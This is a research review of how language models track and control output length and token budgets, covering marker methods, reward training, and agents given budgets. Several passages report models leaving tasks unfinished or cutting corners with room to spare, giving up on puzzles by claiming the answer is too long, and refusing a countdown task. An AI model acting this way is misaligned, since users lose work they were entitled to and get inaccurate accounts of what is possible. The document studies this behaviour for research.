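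Software then deletes the markers. The model doesn't need to keep its own count, because the latest marker shows how many words remain and the next is always one lower.

Xie and Lee chose steps of one because larger steps would make the model count the words in between. In their test, 11 models counted the words in short sentences. Accuracy was at least 95% for sentences of one or two words but averaged under 20% for sentences of ten. These results probably understate what the models can do, because Xie and Lee asked for the number of "tokens" but scored the answers against the number of words. In the TASE benchmark, average accuracy fell that low only for much longer texts.

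The countdown works well for some models. When Xie and Lee asked GPT-4.1 for passages of 1 to 1,000 words on any topic, the countdown raised the share with exactly the right length from 1.9% to 94.2% and cut the average error from 129 words to 2.

The results are less clear for MT-Bench-LI, a set of varied questions with exact target lengths. The paper's abstract says GPT-4.1's exact matches rose from below 30% to above 95%, but the detailed results show a rise from 9.7% to 74.9%. The abstract's figures are closer to those for short news summaries, which rose from 30% to 96%. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on MT-Bench-LI, with quality judged by another model on a ten-point scale.

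| Method | Exact length | Quality | Extra rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 9.7% | 4.84 | 0 |
| Countdown | 74.9% | 4.06 | 0 |
| Draft, then countdown | 66.9% | 5.33 | 0 |
| Repeated revision, with earlier attempts in view | 67.4% | 5.78 | 8.2 on average |

The countdown alone lowered quality, perhaps because the numbers break up the text while the model is still working out what to say. Writing a normal draft first more than made up for this loss. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) reverses the order by having the model count words as it writes and then make the text more fluent, though that second step could change the length again.

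When the countdown fails, the output can be far too long. For 50-word summaries by Qwen3-8B, the countdown raised exact matches from 5% to 91%, but it also raised the average miss from 7 words to 111. The 9% of summaries that failed must therefore have missed by about 1,200 words on average, probably because the model lost track of the countdown and kept writing. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers. Xie and Lee suspect that it treated the countdown as a request to reveal its hidden reasoning.

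On LIFEBench, the countdown raised GPT-4.1's average score for exact targets from 62.9 to 85.9, and its scores stayed above 95 for targets up to about 2,000 words. The countdown supplies a count, but it also makes the model less likely to stop when the content is finished, so this isn't a clean test of whether a missing count was the problem. After a marker such as <800> and its word, the obvious continuation is <799>, even if the answer already seems complete, and the end-of-sequence token becomes likely only after <0>.

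### Markers that a model learns to write

In *Hansel*, Song, Lee and Ko (2025) trained models to write hidden markers at much wider intervals. In one example, a 25-word news summary has a marker at the start for 25 words remaining, then markers at 20, 10 and 0 words remaining. In the main experiments, the markers were 20 words apart instead of ten.

The model writes these markers itself, so it still has to count the words between them. Song and colleagues compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the prompt states the target length but the text has no markers. They used Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, and measured how many words the output was off target on average.

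| Type of text | Usual length, no markers | Usual length, markers | 130 words, no markers | 130 words, markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation | 0.24 | 0.09 | 18.5 | 2.1 |
| Booking dialogues | 0.11 | 0.05 | 23.9 | 7.5 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.47 | 0.26 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| Longer news summaries | 1.56 | 0.39 | 7.4 | 1.0 |

At lengths that were common in training, a small model came within two words of the target on average without any markers. It evidently had enough capacity to count the words in short texts, and training taught it to end them at the right point. The markers helped much more at 130 words, which was far longer than most of the training texts. They split one long count into several short ones, each of a length that was common in training.

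For the longer news summaries, doubling the interval between markers to 40 words raised the average error in total length only from 0.39 to 0.49 words. If the model had often placed its markers several words too early or too late, the error would have been larger. So a model can learn to count 40 words quite accurately, even though models without this training needed a marker at every word in Xie and Lee's method.

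Hitting an exact count can also make a text end badly. One reply about hotels reached its target of 18 words by finishing with the word "Any?". To prevent this, Song and colleagues put the zero marker slightly before the true end in a fifth of the training examples, so that the model would learn to finish its sentence. For the longer summaries, this raised the average length error from 0.17 to 0.39 words.

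### Counts from outside software

Ordinary software can count words perfectly, so the model doesn't have to. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) first tested how well models judge the length of their own writing in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* They had Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B summarise government reports in 100 to 400 tokens, then showed each model its own summaries and asked how long they were.

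The estimates got steadily worse as the summaries got longer, and the same happened with words and sentences. Llama estimated words much better than tokens, and it also came closer to length targets given in words than to those given in tokens. That fits with poor counting causing poor control, but a model that had seen many word counts in training might do better at both tasks for separate reasons. Estimating the length of a finished text is also a different task from tracking length while writing.

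Their fix pauses generation at the end of each sentence, counts the text so far and inserts a marker such as <used_tokens=87>. The prompt explains what the marker means, but the model has to work out how much is left by comparing the count with the target. Each cell below gives the average miss from the target length for government reports, first without the counts and then with them. Targets averaged 250 tokens, 250 words or 17.5 sentences.

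| Model | Tokens | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 108.7 / 33.9 | 32.8 / 16.2 | 2.9 / 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 / 22.8 | 60.6 / 21.2 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.2 / 61.3 | 70.7 / 32.0 | 15.9 / 1.4 |

The method works best for sentence targets because each sentence gets its own marker. With token and word targets, the model still has to estimate the length of its last sentence, and the remaining errors for the two larger models are about one sentence long.

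Qwen3-4B is the exception. The counts slightly increased its average miss on token targets, even though the share of its summaries within ten tokens of the target rose from 12% to 21%, so some of the others must have missed by more than before. When Xiao and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, the average miss fell to 26.3 tokens. The example didn't make the counts more accurate, so it presumably helped by showing the model how to use them.

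Inserted counts can also make a model focus too much on length. On general questions with token targets, they lowered Qwen3-8B's quality score from 7.8 to 6.8 without reducing its average miss from the target. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers with counts inserted solved both problems, bringing the average miss down to 16 tokens and the quality score up to 8.0. Fine-tuning without counts gave an average miss of 24 tokens and took at least four times as much training to reach a given accuracy.

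### The count and the training together

Chen, Yu and Li (2026), in *DcLM*, provide the best evidence on whether the count or the ability to use it was missing. They also use an outside counter, but each of their markers states the target, the words written and the words left. For a target of L words, the markers come at positions

k(i) = ⌊L × (1 − αⁱ)⌋

where i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the brackets mean rounding down. With α = 0.3, a 33-word answer has markers after 23, 30 and 32 words, plus one at the start. The marker after 23 words is <33|23|10>. Markers are therefore sparse at first and dense near the end, where the model has to prepare to stop.

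During training, the model reads the markers but gets no reward for predicting them, so it learns to write text that fits them. Chen and colleagues tested several versions of Llama-3.2-3B on stories averaging 493 words.

| Version | Average miss | Within 5 words | Quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21% | 8% | 4.64 |
| Fine-tuned, no markers | 11% | 9% | 4.33 |
| Markers, no fine-tuning | 10% | 22% | 4.37 |
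| Markers and fine-tuning | 0.3% | 97% | 4.66 |
| Fine-tuned to predict the markers too | 245% | 1% | 3.15 |

Giving the model an exact count halved its average length error, and so did fine-tuning it without the count. Doing both almost eliminated the error. The original model evidently lacked an accurate count and had not learned to adjust its length consistently in response to one.

The last row seems to contradict *Hansel*, in which models wrote their own markers successfully. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to interference between predicting markers and writing the story. But their markers are also harder to produce, because each contains three numbers and the spacing is uneven, and their stories are several times longer than the texts Song and colleagues tested. So the result is weak evidence that models can't learn to write their own markers.

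More frequent markers made the length more accurate but the writing worse. With a marker every 20 words, the average miss was 3.2% and quality was 4.57. With a marker after every word, the average miss was 0.1%, but quality fell to 3.40. Xie and Lee found a similar loss of quality with their countdown, which also has a marker for every word.

Even with exact counts and training, very long texts remained difficult. On writing tasks of up to 6,000 words, the share of outputs within 20 words of the target rose from 15% to 80%, but the average miss was still 235 words, so the other 20% missed by an average of at least about 1,100 words. The markers give the model the remaining word count but not the content to fill it, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the 3-billion-parameter model is too small for such texts.

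### Rewarding the right length

*LARFT* trains the model to control length without any markers in the finished answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and training makes the better ones more likely. If c is the requested number of words and L the number written, the reward is

reward = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

For each request, the model writes four answers. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

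| Words written | Reward | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.8 | None |
| 450 | 0.9 | More likely |
| 550 | 0.9 | More likely |
| 700 | 0.6 | Less likely |

A poor answer can become more likely if the other three are worse. The reward also applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show which words made the text too long.

*LARFT* therefore adds a second task. It shows the model each answer again and asks how many words it contains. The 700-word answer is a failure on the first task but a perfectly good example for the second, with 700 as the correct response. The total loss is

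total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × counting loss

The weight λ starts at 0.01 and falls smoothly to zero by the end of training, so the counting task matters most early on.

The team trained four models on 8,732 requests with targets from 10 to 4,000 words. The table gives the models' LIFEBench scores, excluding targets above 4,000 words.

| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning only | *LARFT* |
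|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 26.9 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 29.0 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 42.6 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

On average, reinforcement learning alone produced about two thirds of *LARFT*'s improvement over the original models. This training rewarded the models for ending at the right length, without giving them a count or any counting exercises.

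Supervised fine-tuning made all four models worse, although it had helped in the studies by Song, Xiao and Chen and their colleagues. *LARFT* suggests that this happened because long answers dominate this kind of training and because a model that sees only correct examples doesn't learn to recognize when an answer misses its target length. The wider range of target lengths may also matter, since Song and Xiao and their colleagues worked mostly with texts no longer than a few hundred words.

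### Counting better without hitting the target

*LARFT* tested what the counting task contributes by training models on it alone. Their scores for following length instructions barely changed. Llama-3.2-3B went from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8.

The counting exercises helped once they were followed by reinforcement learning. Averaged over the four models, training on the counting exercises first gave scores 3.9 points higher than reinforcement learning alone, but 3.0 points lower than the full method, which trains both skills together. These differences put the full method 6.9 points ahead of reinforcement learning alone, but its lead in the main results is 9.5 points, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

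A model can therefore learn to report the length of a text without using that ability when it writes. This makes sense because the counting task rewards the right number after the text is finished and never affects the decision to stop. Reinforcement learning rewards that decision directly, and the model can then base it on a more accurate count. The gap between having a count and using it also explains why inserted counts hardly helped Qwen3-4B with token targets until it was given an example, and why Chen and colleagues needed both markers and training.

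The counting task may also help in a way unrelated to length, by keeping the model's answers varied, which gives the training more alternatives to compare. With reinforcement learning alone, the answers quickly became less varied and progress levelled off, while with *LARFT* they stayed more varied. A control with an equally large but unrelated task, such as naming the topic of each answer, would show whether the benefit comes from counting itself.

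According to *LARFT*, counting first gives a weaker result because models lose the skill during later training. That explanation is doubtful, because the full method also stops training the skill by the end. Keeping the counting task's weight constant lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 80.6 to 73.4, barely above the 70.9 for reinforcement learning alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from counting early in training and then concentrating on the target.

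### What the trained models' probes read

The team also looked for the improvement inside Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. They trained linear probes to predict the length of the finished answer from the hidden states at its first and last tokens.

| Position | Where length becomes readable | *LARFT*'s interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| First token | From about layer 10 | Planning |
| Last token | From about layer 2 | Awareness of what it has written |

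This pattern fits earlier findings, in which Moon and colleagues could read the step number of a summary from the second layer and Dong and colleagues predicted total length best from the middle layers. At both positions, the correlation between predicted and actual length was highest overall after *LARFT* training.

The first-token result is weak evidence of better planning, because every prompt stated a target between 128 and 512 words, and a probe can do well just by reading that target. If training makes answers come closer to their targets, the same probe will predict their length better even if the hidden states haven't changed. A fairer test would use many answers to requests for the same length and check whether the probe could predict which ones would run long.

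The last-token result has a similar weakness, because the hidden state may contain the target or the token's position, and either would help a probe predict the length. The experiment used only 100 prompts, which is few for a model whose hidden states have thousands of dimensions. The team also didn't probe a copy of the model with random weights as a control. The probe results are compatible with a better internal count, but the counting experiments are much stronger evidence about what the training changed.

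### What the repairs cost

Zhang and colleagues compared several of these methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with exact length targets from 32 to 1,024 tokens. Their own method uses the separate value model that predicts the remaining length.

| Method | Generation passes | Average miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 71% | 30.9 |
| Countdown prompt | 1 | 141% | 28.8 |
| Eight attempts, keeping the closest | 8 | 29% | 58.1 |
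| Value model | 1 | 44% | 64.8 |
| Counts inserted between segments | 8 | 16% | 66.6 |
| Repeated revision | 8 | 14% | 71.3 |
| Repeated revision with the value model | 8 | 6% | 83.6 |

The countdown prompt did worse than a plain request here. It uses one marker per word, so it doesn't suit token targets, and Xie and Lee also found it unreliable in several small models. Keeping the closest of eight attempts cut the average miss by more than half, even though it gives the model no information about length. Some of the apparent length control in such comparisons therefore comes from the software choosing among attempts.

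A countdown adds many tokens. If each marker takes three tokens, a 500-word answer needs about 2,150 tokens instead of 650, or about 2,800 if the model writes a draft first. *Hansel* needs only 26 markers for the same answer, and DcLM needs seven with α = 0.3.

Outside counts take little computation, but the software has to interrupt the model to insert them. Xiao and colleagues warn that this can slow down servers that generate many answers at once. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (Yuan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposed an earlier three-stage method that inserts counts within sentences. Xiao and colleagues built a version of it for comparison, which used about five times as many tokens as their own method and produced lower-quality text.

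*LARFT* adds no computation when the trained model writes an answer, but the paper estimates that the counting task adds about a fifth to the computation needed for reinforcement learning. In its results table, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.5% to 74.5%, although the paper describes the effect on other abilities as negligible and reports a largest drop of 2.0 points on tests of knowledge, maths and science. Reinforcement learning without the counting task lowered Llama's accuracy to 74.2%, so the reward for length probably caused most of the drop. Both Qwen models stayed within about two points of their original maths scores.

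## Token budgets and context limits in reasoning models and agents

People usually set length targets for text they intend to read, whereas reasoning models and agents have to work within a token budget. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and an agent, which calls tools such as a search engine or a command line over many turns, can use hundreds of thousands. If the model misjudges its budget, it may run out of tokens before reaching an answer or give up with most of them unused.

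### Thinking for a set number of tokens

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow instructions such as "Think for 1,000 tokens." Each maths problem in the training came with a random target between 100 and 4,000 tokens. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the target and L is the number of tokens written, the reward is

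reward = c − α × |n − L|

with α = 0.0003. This produced a model called L1-Exact. The researchers then trained a second version, L1-Max, which treats the target as a maximum:

reward = c × clip(α × (n − L) + 0.5, 0, 1)

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a target of 1,000 tokens, and assuming the same α in both formulas, the rewards are as follows.

| Response | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
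|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.30 | 0 |

L1-Exact loses reward for finishing early, even with a correct answer, while L1-Max gains reward for finishing early. Under L1-Exact's reward formula, a correct answer has to miss the target length by more than 3,300 tokens before it scores worse than a wrong answer of exactly the right length, so correctness nearly always matters more than length.

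On maths problems, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target. But long and short responses cancel out in this average, so two responses of 800 and 1,200 tokens would together have an error of zero for a target of 1,000. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't cancel out, was 18%. The table also shows the errors after 500 more training steps.

| Type of question | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Average error, more training | Root-mean-square error, more training |
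|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3% | 18% | 3% | 10% |
| General reasoning | 21% | 31% | 11% | 17% |
| General knowledge | 41% | 43% | 24% | 33% |

The misses on maths fell on both sides of the target. On general knowledge, the two errors are almost the same before the extra training, so most responses probably missed in the same direction. Aggarwal and Welleck found that the largest general-knowledge errors came at high budgets, and most of those questions didn't need long reasoning. The model probably stopped before reaching the budget because it had nothing left to work out, much as GPT-4o stopped at about 1,000 words in LIFEBench.

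L1 is given its target length once, in the prompt, with no running count. To come this close over as many as 3,600 tokens, it must be able to estimate how far along it is, or have learned kinds of reasoning that tend to have the right length. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in responses of 4,096 tokens as in responses of 512. Steering vectors that change the style of reasoning also change its length, without any need for a count. Aggarwal and Welleck didn't examine hidden states, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

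### Forcing a stop

An earlier method, S1, uses software outside the model to control the length of its reasoning. When the budget runs out, the software cuts off the reasoning and prompts the model for an answer. If the model starts to finish early, the software inserts "Wait" to make it continue. This guarantees the right length, but the model can't prepare for the cutoff.

At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 solved at least twice as many problems as S1, a difference of 20 to 25 percentage points. Some of this gap may come from L1's extra training on short reasoning. Aggarwal and Welleck applied S1 to a model trained with up to 24,000 tokens of context, whereas L1's training had a limit of about 4,000. The length targets seem to have reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. L1-Exact scored about one percentage point below a model trained with the same 4,000-token limit and no targets,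 and L1-Max matched that model.

In one printed example, L1 leaves out a check and makes an arithmetic error when its budget is small. The problem is to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers, and the answer is 540. With a target of 512 tokens, the model set up the right final calculation but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, which is 100,000 too much, and answered 625.6. With a target of 3,600, it added them correctly, checked the square root and answered 540. The short response is wrong but complete, whereas a forced stop could have cut the longer one off mid-step. Short reasoning can also work well. At a little over 800 tokens per problem, L1-Max averaged 48% on four sets of maths problems, compared with 46% for the much larger GPT-4o.

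### A countdown from the interface

Some of Anthropic's models receive a running token count from the software, so they don't have to keep one themselves. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 received this information automatically as of late November 2026. At the start of each request, a tag in the prompt gives the size of the context window, which is 200,000 tokens for both models. After each tool call, another tag gives the number of tokens used and the number left, such as 35,000 and 165,000. The count can be out of date between tool calls. If the model writes 10,000 tokens before its next call, the number left in the last tag is 10,000 too high.

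Most newer Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 but not Sonnet 5, can work with a task budget instead. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes this as a test feature in which a developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for everything the model does in response to one user message. The software inserts a countdown marker and updates it as the model works. The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action. A separate setting limits the output of each request and cuts the text off at that limit.

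In the documented example, a user asks for a security check of some code and sets a budget of 100,000 tokens. The model calls a tool, reads the result, calls another tool and then writes its report.

| Request | New tool result | Tokens the model generates | Budget remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 100,000 |
| 1 | | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 81,000 |

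The developer's software resends the whole conversation with each request, but each piece counts against the budget only once. The three requests send about 20,800 tokens in total, many of them repeats, while the budget falls by 19,000.

A model that reads "81,000" in its context need not have counted anything. It also couldn't have worked out this number from the length of its own output, because the 15,000 tokens it generated would leave 85,000, and tool results used another 4,000. Such an estimate can be much further off after the developer's software replaces old messages with a summary. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model has used 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget before the summary. The software has to pass on the remaining budget of 83,000 tokens, because the shortened conversation no longer shows how much the model has used.

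This makes probing results harder to interpret. As with the targets in *LARFT*'s prompts, a probe for the remaining budget might only be finding a copy of the stated number. A better test would change the number and keep the rest of the conversation the same. If the model then finished early, it would be responding to the stated number rather than to its own count.

### Agents that read the budget and overspend

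Anthropic describes the countdown as a signal that Claude uses to pace itself. Other models don't necessarily use such a signal without training. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn. The agents were Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Most tests used AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to carry out requests in simulated apps. The team limited turns, app calls or tokens, and trained a separate agent for each kind of limit.

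Within a budget of 36 turns, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model solved only 37% of the tasks, and the smaller model solved 19%. When the budget was in tokens, the larger model stayed within it in fewer than half of its runs. Both models were given the exact remaining budget, so poor counting can't explain why they exceeded it. Training them to complete tasks, with the same budget information in the prompt but no penalty for exceeding the budget, improved the results, but the models still had weak control over how much they used.

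The team compared eleven training rewards. The table shows four of them for runs that end after 18 or 25 turns, given a budget of 20 turns. The last column shows how many percentage points fewer tasks each method solved within budget than the best method at that budget, averaged across budgets.

| Training reward | Solves it in 18 | Solves it in 25 | Fails in 18 | Fails in 25 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
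| Task success only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not ranked |
| Forced stop at 20 turns | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Zero for overspending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Minus one for overspending | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.0 |

The second and third methods give the same rewards, but the third worked better. A forced stop keeps anything after turn 20 out of the training data. Without one, if another attempt at the same task succeeds within budget, training makes the whole over-budget run less likely, including the actions after turn 20. So a forced stop can be a disadvantage in training as well as in use.

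The harshest penalty made agents stay within budget most reliably but solve fewer tasks in time. An agent trained this way gets a higher reward for failing at turn 18 than for succeeding at turn 21, and Lamb and colleagues suggest that it becomes hesitant near the limit. The smallest average gap, 2.9 points, came from a reward that combines two penalties, one based on how often the agent exceeds a given budget and the other on how far it exceeds it.

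Three of the trained agents also made more app calls per turn when they had fewer turns, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 turns compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. The agent trained only for task success made about one call per turn at every budget. These figures cover only the runs that finished within budget. Making several calls in one turn makes a run more likely to finish in 10 turns, so this selection could produce part of the difference. Still, agents responded to budgets that weren't in their training, and those with turn budgets also did so in a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

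DcLM showed the same division of labour for word targets, where the best results needed both an exact count and training to use it.

### Estimating what a task still needs

An agent that knows its remaining budget still has to estimate how much more the task will use to judge whether the budget is enough. That estimate is much closer to remaining length than to remaining budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models make this estimate. They recorded each agent doing a task without a budget, then replayed the run turn by turn. At each turn, they told the model how much it had used so far and asked it either to give a range that would contain the amount still needed or to say that the task was impossible within the limit.

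The table shows the results for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The last column counts only runs that succeeded.

| Model | Problems solved | Ranges that contained the true amount |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 Instant was right most often, but its ranges were probably wider than those of Opus or Sonnet, because it scored lower than both on a measure that also penalises wide ranges. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. Evidently, a model can have an exact count of its past use and still forecast its future use poorly.

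The models also predicted failure late. In runs that would fail, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping a run at the first prediction of failure would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Supervised training raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 26% to about 90%. Its predicted token ranges improved less, containing the true amount 11% of the time before training and 47% after supervised training and reinforcement learning. A model can raise this figure just by giving wider ranges. When the team trained it to give ranges 1,000 tokens wide, the ranges contained the true amount over 90% of the time, but they were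 of little use because the limit for the whole puzzle was only 2,500 tokens.

Even a correct forecast might not change what an agent does. The replay prompts for an estimate at every turn, but an agent in ordinary use may never make one.

### Hurrying with room to spare

The agents in *BAGEN* tended to underestimate the work ahead. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, found a different problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the model's first weeks of use. Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that the model began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions near the end of its context window. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it still had plenty of room. Cognition wrote that the model "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left" and gives very precise but wrong estimates.

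The delay in Sonnet 4.5's context tags can't explain this error. An outdated number makes the remaining space look larger than it is, but Cognition saw the model underestimate it. It isn't clear what figures the model had in its context during these sessions.

Cognition's remedy is more informative. The company switched to a version of the model with a million-token window but kept actual use below 200,000 tokens, and it says the hurrying stopped. The tag probably then showed a budget of a million tokens. If so, the model was responding to the stated limit and not to the amount of text it had processed. This resembles the changed-number test, but without a controlled comparison. The larger-window setting might also have changed something else, and Nolan gives no figures for how often the model hurried before or after.

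Other Claude models don't necessarily make the same error. *Context Language Models* (2026) asked three models to estimate the length of their own prompts on 50 inputs. GPT-5.4's estimates were closest to the true lengths, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which doesn't receive context tags, underestimated them. A model that underestimates how much context it has used would overestimate how much is left, the reverse of what Cognition saw in Sonnet 4.5.

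For long prompts, the models tended to repeat certain estimates, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens. This looks more like choosing among familiar numbers than reading a gradually changing count. It is consistent with the gap Dong and colleagues found between what probes could read and what models could report. Including token counts in the prompt made the estimates more accurate, especially when the counts were closer to the question.

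### "Context anxiety" in a puzzle

Cognition called the hurrying "context anxiety". *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a statement in the model's reasoning that the full answer would be too long to write, which is easier to detect than hurrying. The term describes the text and doesn't imply that the model feels anxious.

They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With d disks, the shortest solution has

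2^d − 1 moves

so 7 disks take 127 moves and 12 disks take 4,095. Six models got 30 problems at each of nine sizes from 2 to 12 disks, and 1,585 of the 1,620 runs were usable. Two of the models were from Anthropic (Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5), and the others were o4-mini, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Sonnet 3.7 gave up with such a statement in 73% of its failures and DeepSeek R1 in 66%, compared with only 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini. Sonnet 4.5, whose behavior prompted the name for this phenomenon, was therefore one of the least affected models on this task.

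Igbinedion and colleagues' figures for 12 disks don't support their claim that all the problems are well within the models' output limits. At 13 tokens per move, a full solution takes about 53,000 tokens, which leaves DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 less than 7,000 of their 60,000 for reasoning. For the Claude models they give 25 tokens per move, so a full solution would take about 102,000 tokens, far above the limit of 64,000. That rate may be too high, because Sonnet 4.5 reportedly solved 2% of these problems. If the rate is right, a Claude response that described the answer as too long was correct. The smaller puzzles are a better test, because a 10-disk solution takes about 26,000 tokens even at that rate.

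### What the token estimates measure

To explain why models gave up, the team compared the number of tokens a model estimated with the number it used:

ratio = estimated tokens / actual tokens

The estimates were on average 24% too high in runs with anxious statements and 19% too low in runs without them. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that models give up because they expect to need too many tokens.

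The estimates can't show this, because the team asked for them after the model had finished. The prompt shows the model its own solution and asks how many tokens the final answer contains, not counting the reasoning. This tests whether a model can count the tokens in a finished text. It doesn't measure how many tokens the model expected to need, either before it started or when it gave up.

The two groups of runs may also contain different kinds of answers. For example, a model might solve a 7-disk puzzle in 1,650 tokens and estimate 1,340, which is 19% too low. In another run, it might stop with a 50-token statement that the list of moves would be too long, and estimate 62 tokens. That estimate is 24% too high, but it doesn't show how long the model thought the full solution would be. Asking for an estimate before the first move, and again at intervals during the reasoning, would test the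 explanation directly.

When the same model solved puzzles of the same size, its accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in runs where the reasoning contained an anxious statement. Correct answers in those runs took about 2,300 more tokens, or 54% more. This comparison controls for model and puzzle size but doesn't show what caused the errors. Losing track of the disks, for example, may lead a model to write more, declare the answer too long and get it wrong. Runs in which the model refuses to list the moves are also wrong by definition.

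The result for token use didn't replicate in a second task, in which models had to find the shortest path through a grid. Accuracy was again lower with anxious statements, but correct answers were shorter, not longer. The automatic detector for these statements is also rough. Compared with human judgments of 50 pieces of reasoning, it had a false-positive rate of 21% and missed 20% of the real cases.

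### Training without the anxious statements

The best evidence that models can do without this behaviour comes from fine-tuning. Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on reasoning that led to correct solutions and contained no anxious statements. The training covered the reasoning but not the final list of moves. For comparison, they trained another copy on correct solutions without filtering out these statements. The table shows accuracy on puzzle sizes and a task that weren't in the training data.

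| Task | Original | Trained on filtered reasoning | Trained on all correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest path, 5×5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Shortest path, 7×7 grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The filtered training reduced the rate of anxious statements from 28% to 12% with 5 disks and from 63% to 34% with 7. It raised accuracy much less. If each row covers 30 problems, as in the main test, the model solved two more 5-disk puzzles and one more 7-disk puzzle. Most 7-disk failures evidently had another cause.

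Filtering made the largest difference with 5 disks, where unfiltered training lowered accuracy by 30 points. Correct solutions with anxious statements were longer in the main test, so the filter probably also removed long, roundabout reasoning, which may explain the difference better than the statements themselves. A control that removed equally long reasoning without such statements would separate the effect of length from that of the statements. On the small grids, training with or without the filter gave most of the improvement.

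The paper doesn't report whether the fine-tuned model estimated token counts any better. The model's wrong attempts ran to as many as 38,000 tokens, so a model that no longer stops early can use far more tokens on problems it still can't solve. Early stopping in *BAGEN* avoids this waste, and how long a model should continue depends on whether it can distinguish problems it can solve from those it can't.

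### A "desperate" direction

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) provides one published observation of Sonnet 4.5's internal activations when it runs low on tokens. The paper describes directions in the model's hidden states that correspond to emotion words. To find them, the researchers had the model write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions and recorded its activations as it read the stories. Deep into a coding session, the "desperate" direction became active when the model's text noted how fast it was using its token budget.

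This example shows that the "desperate" direction can be active when the budget is low, but not how often that happens or whether the direction made the model hurry. Anthropic found that these directions mostly follow the emotional content of the current passage rather than a lasting state. The direction may have responded to a sentence about running short, which would sound desperate in a story too, rather than to an internal measure of the remaining budget. Researchers could investigate this by rerunning the session with different token counts in the text and the same work left to do. To test whether the direction makes the model hurry, they could add or remove it and see whether the model skips steps.
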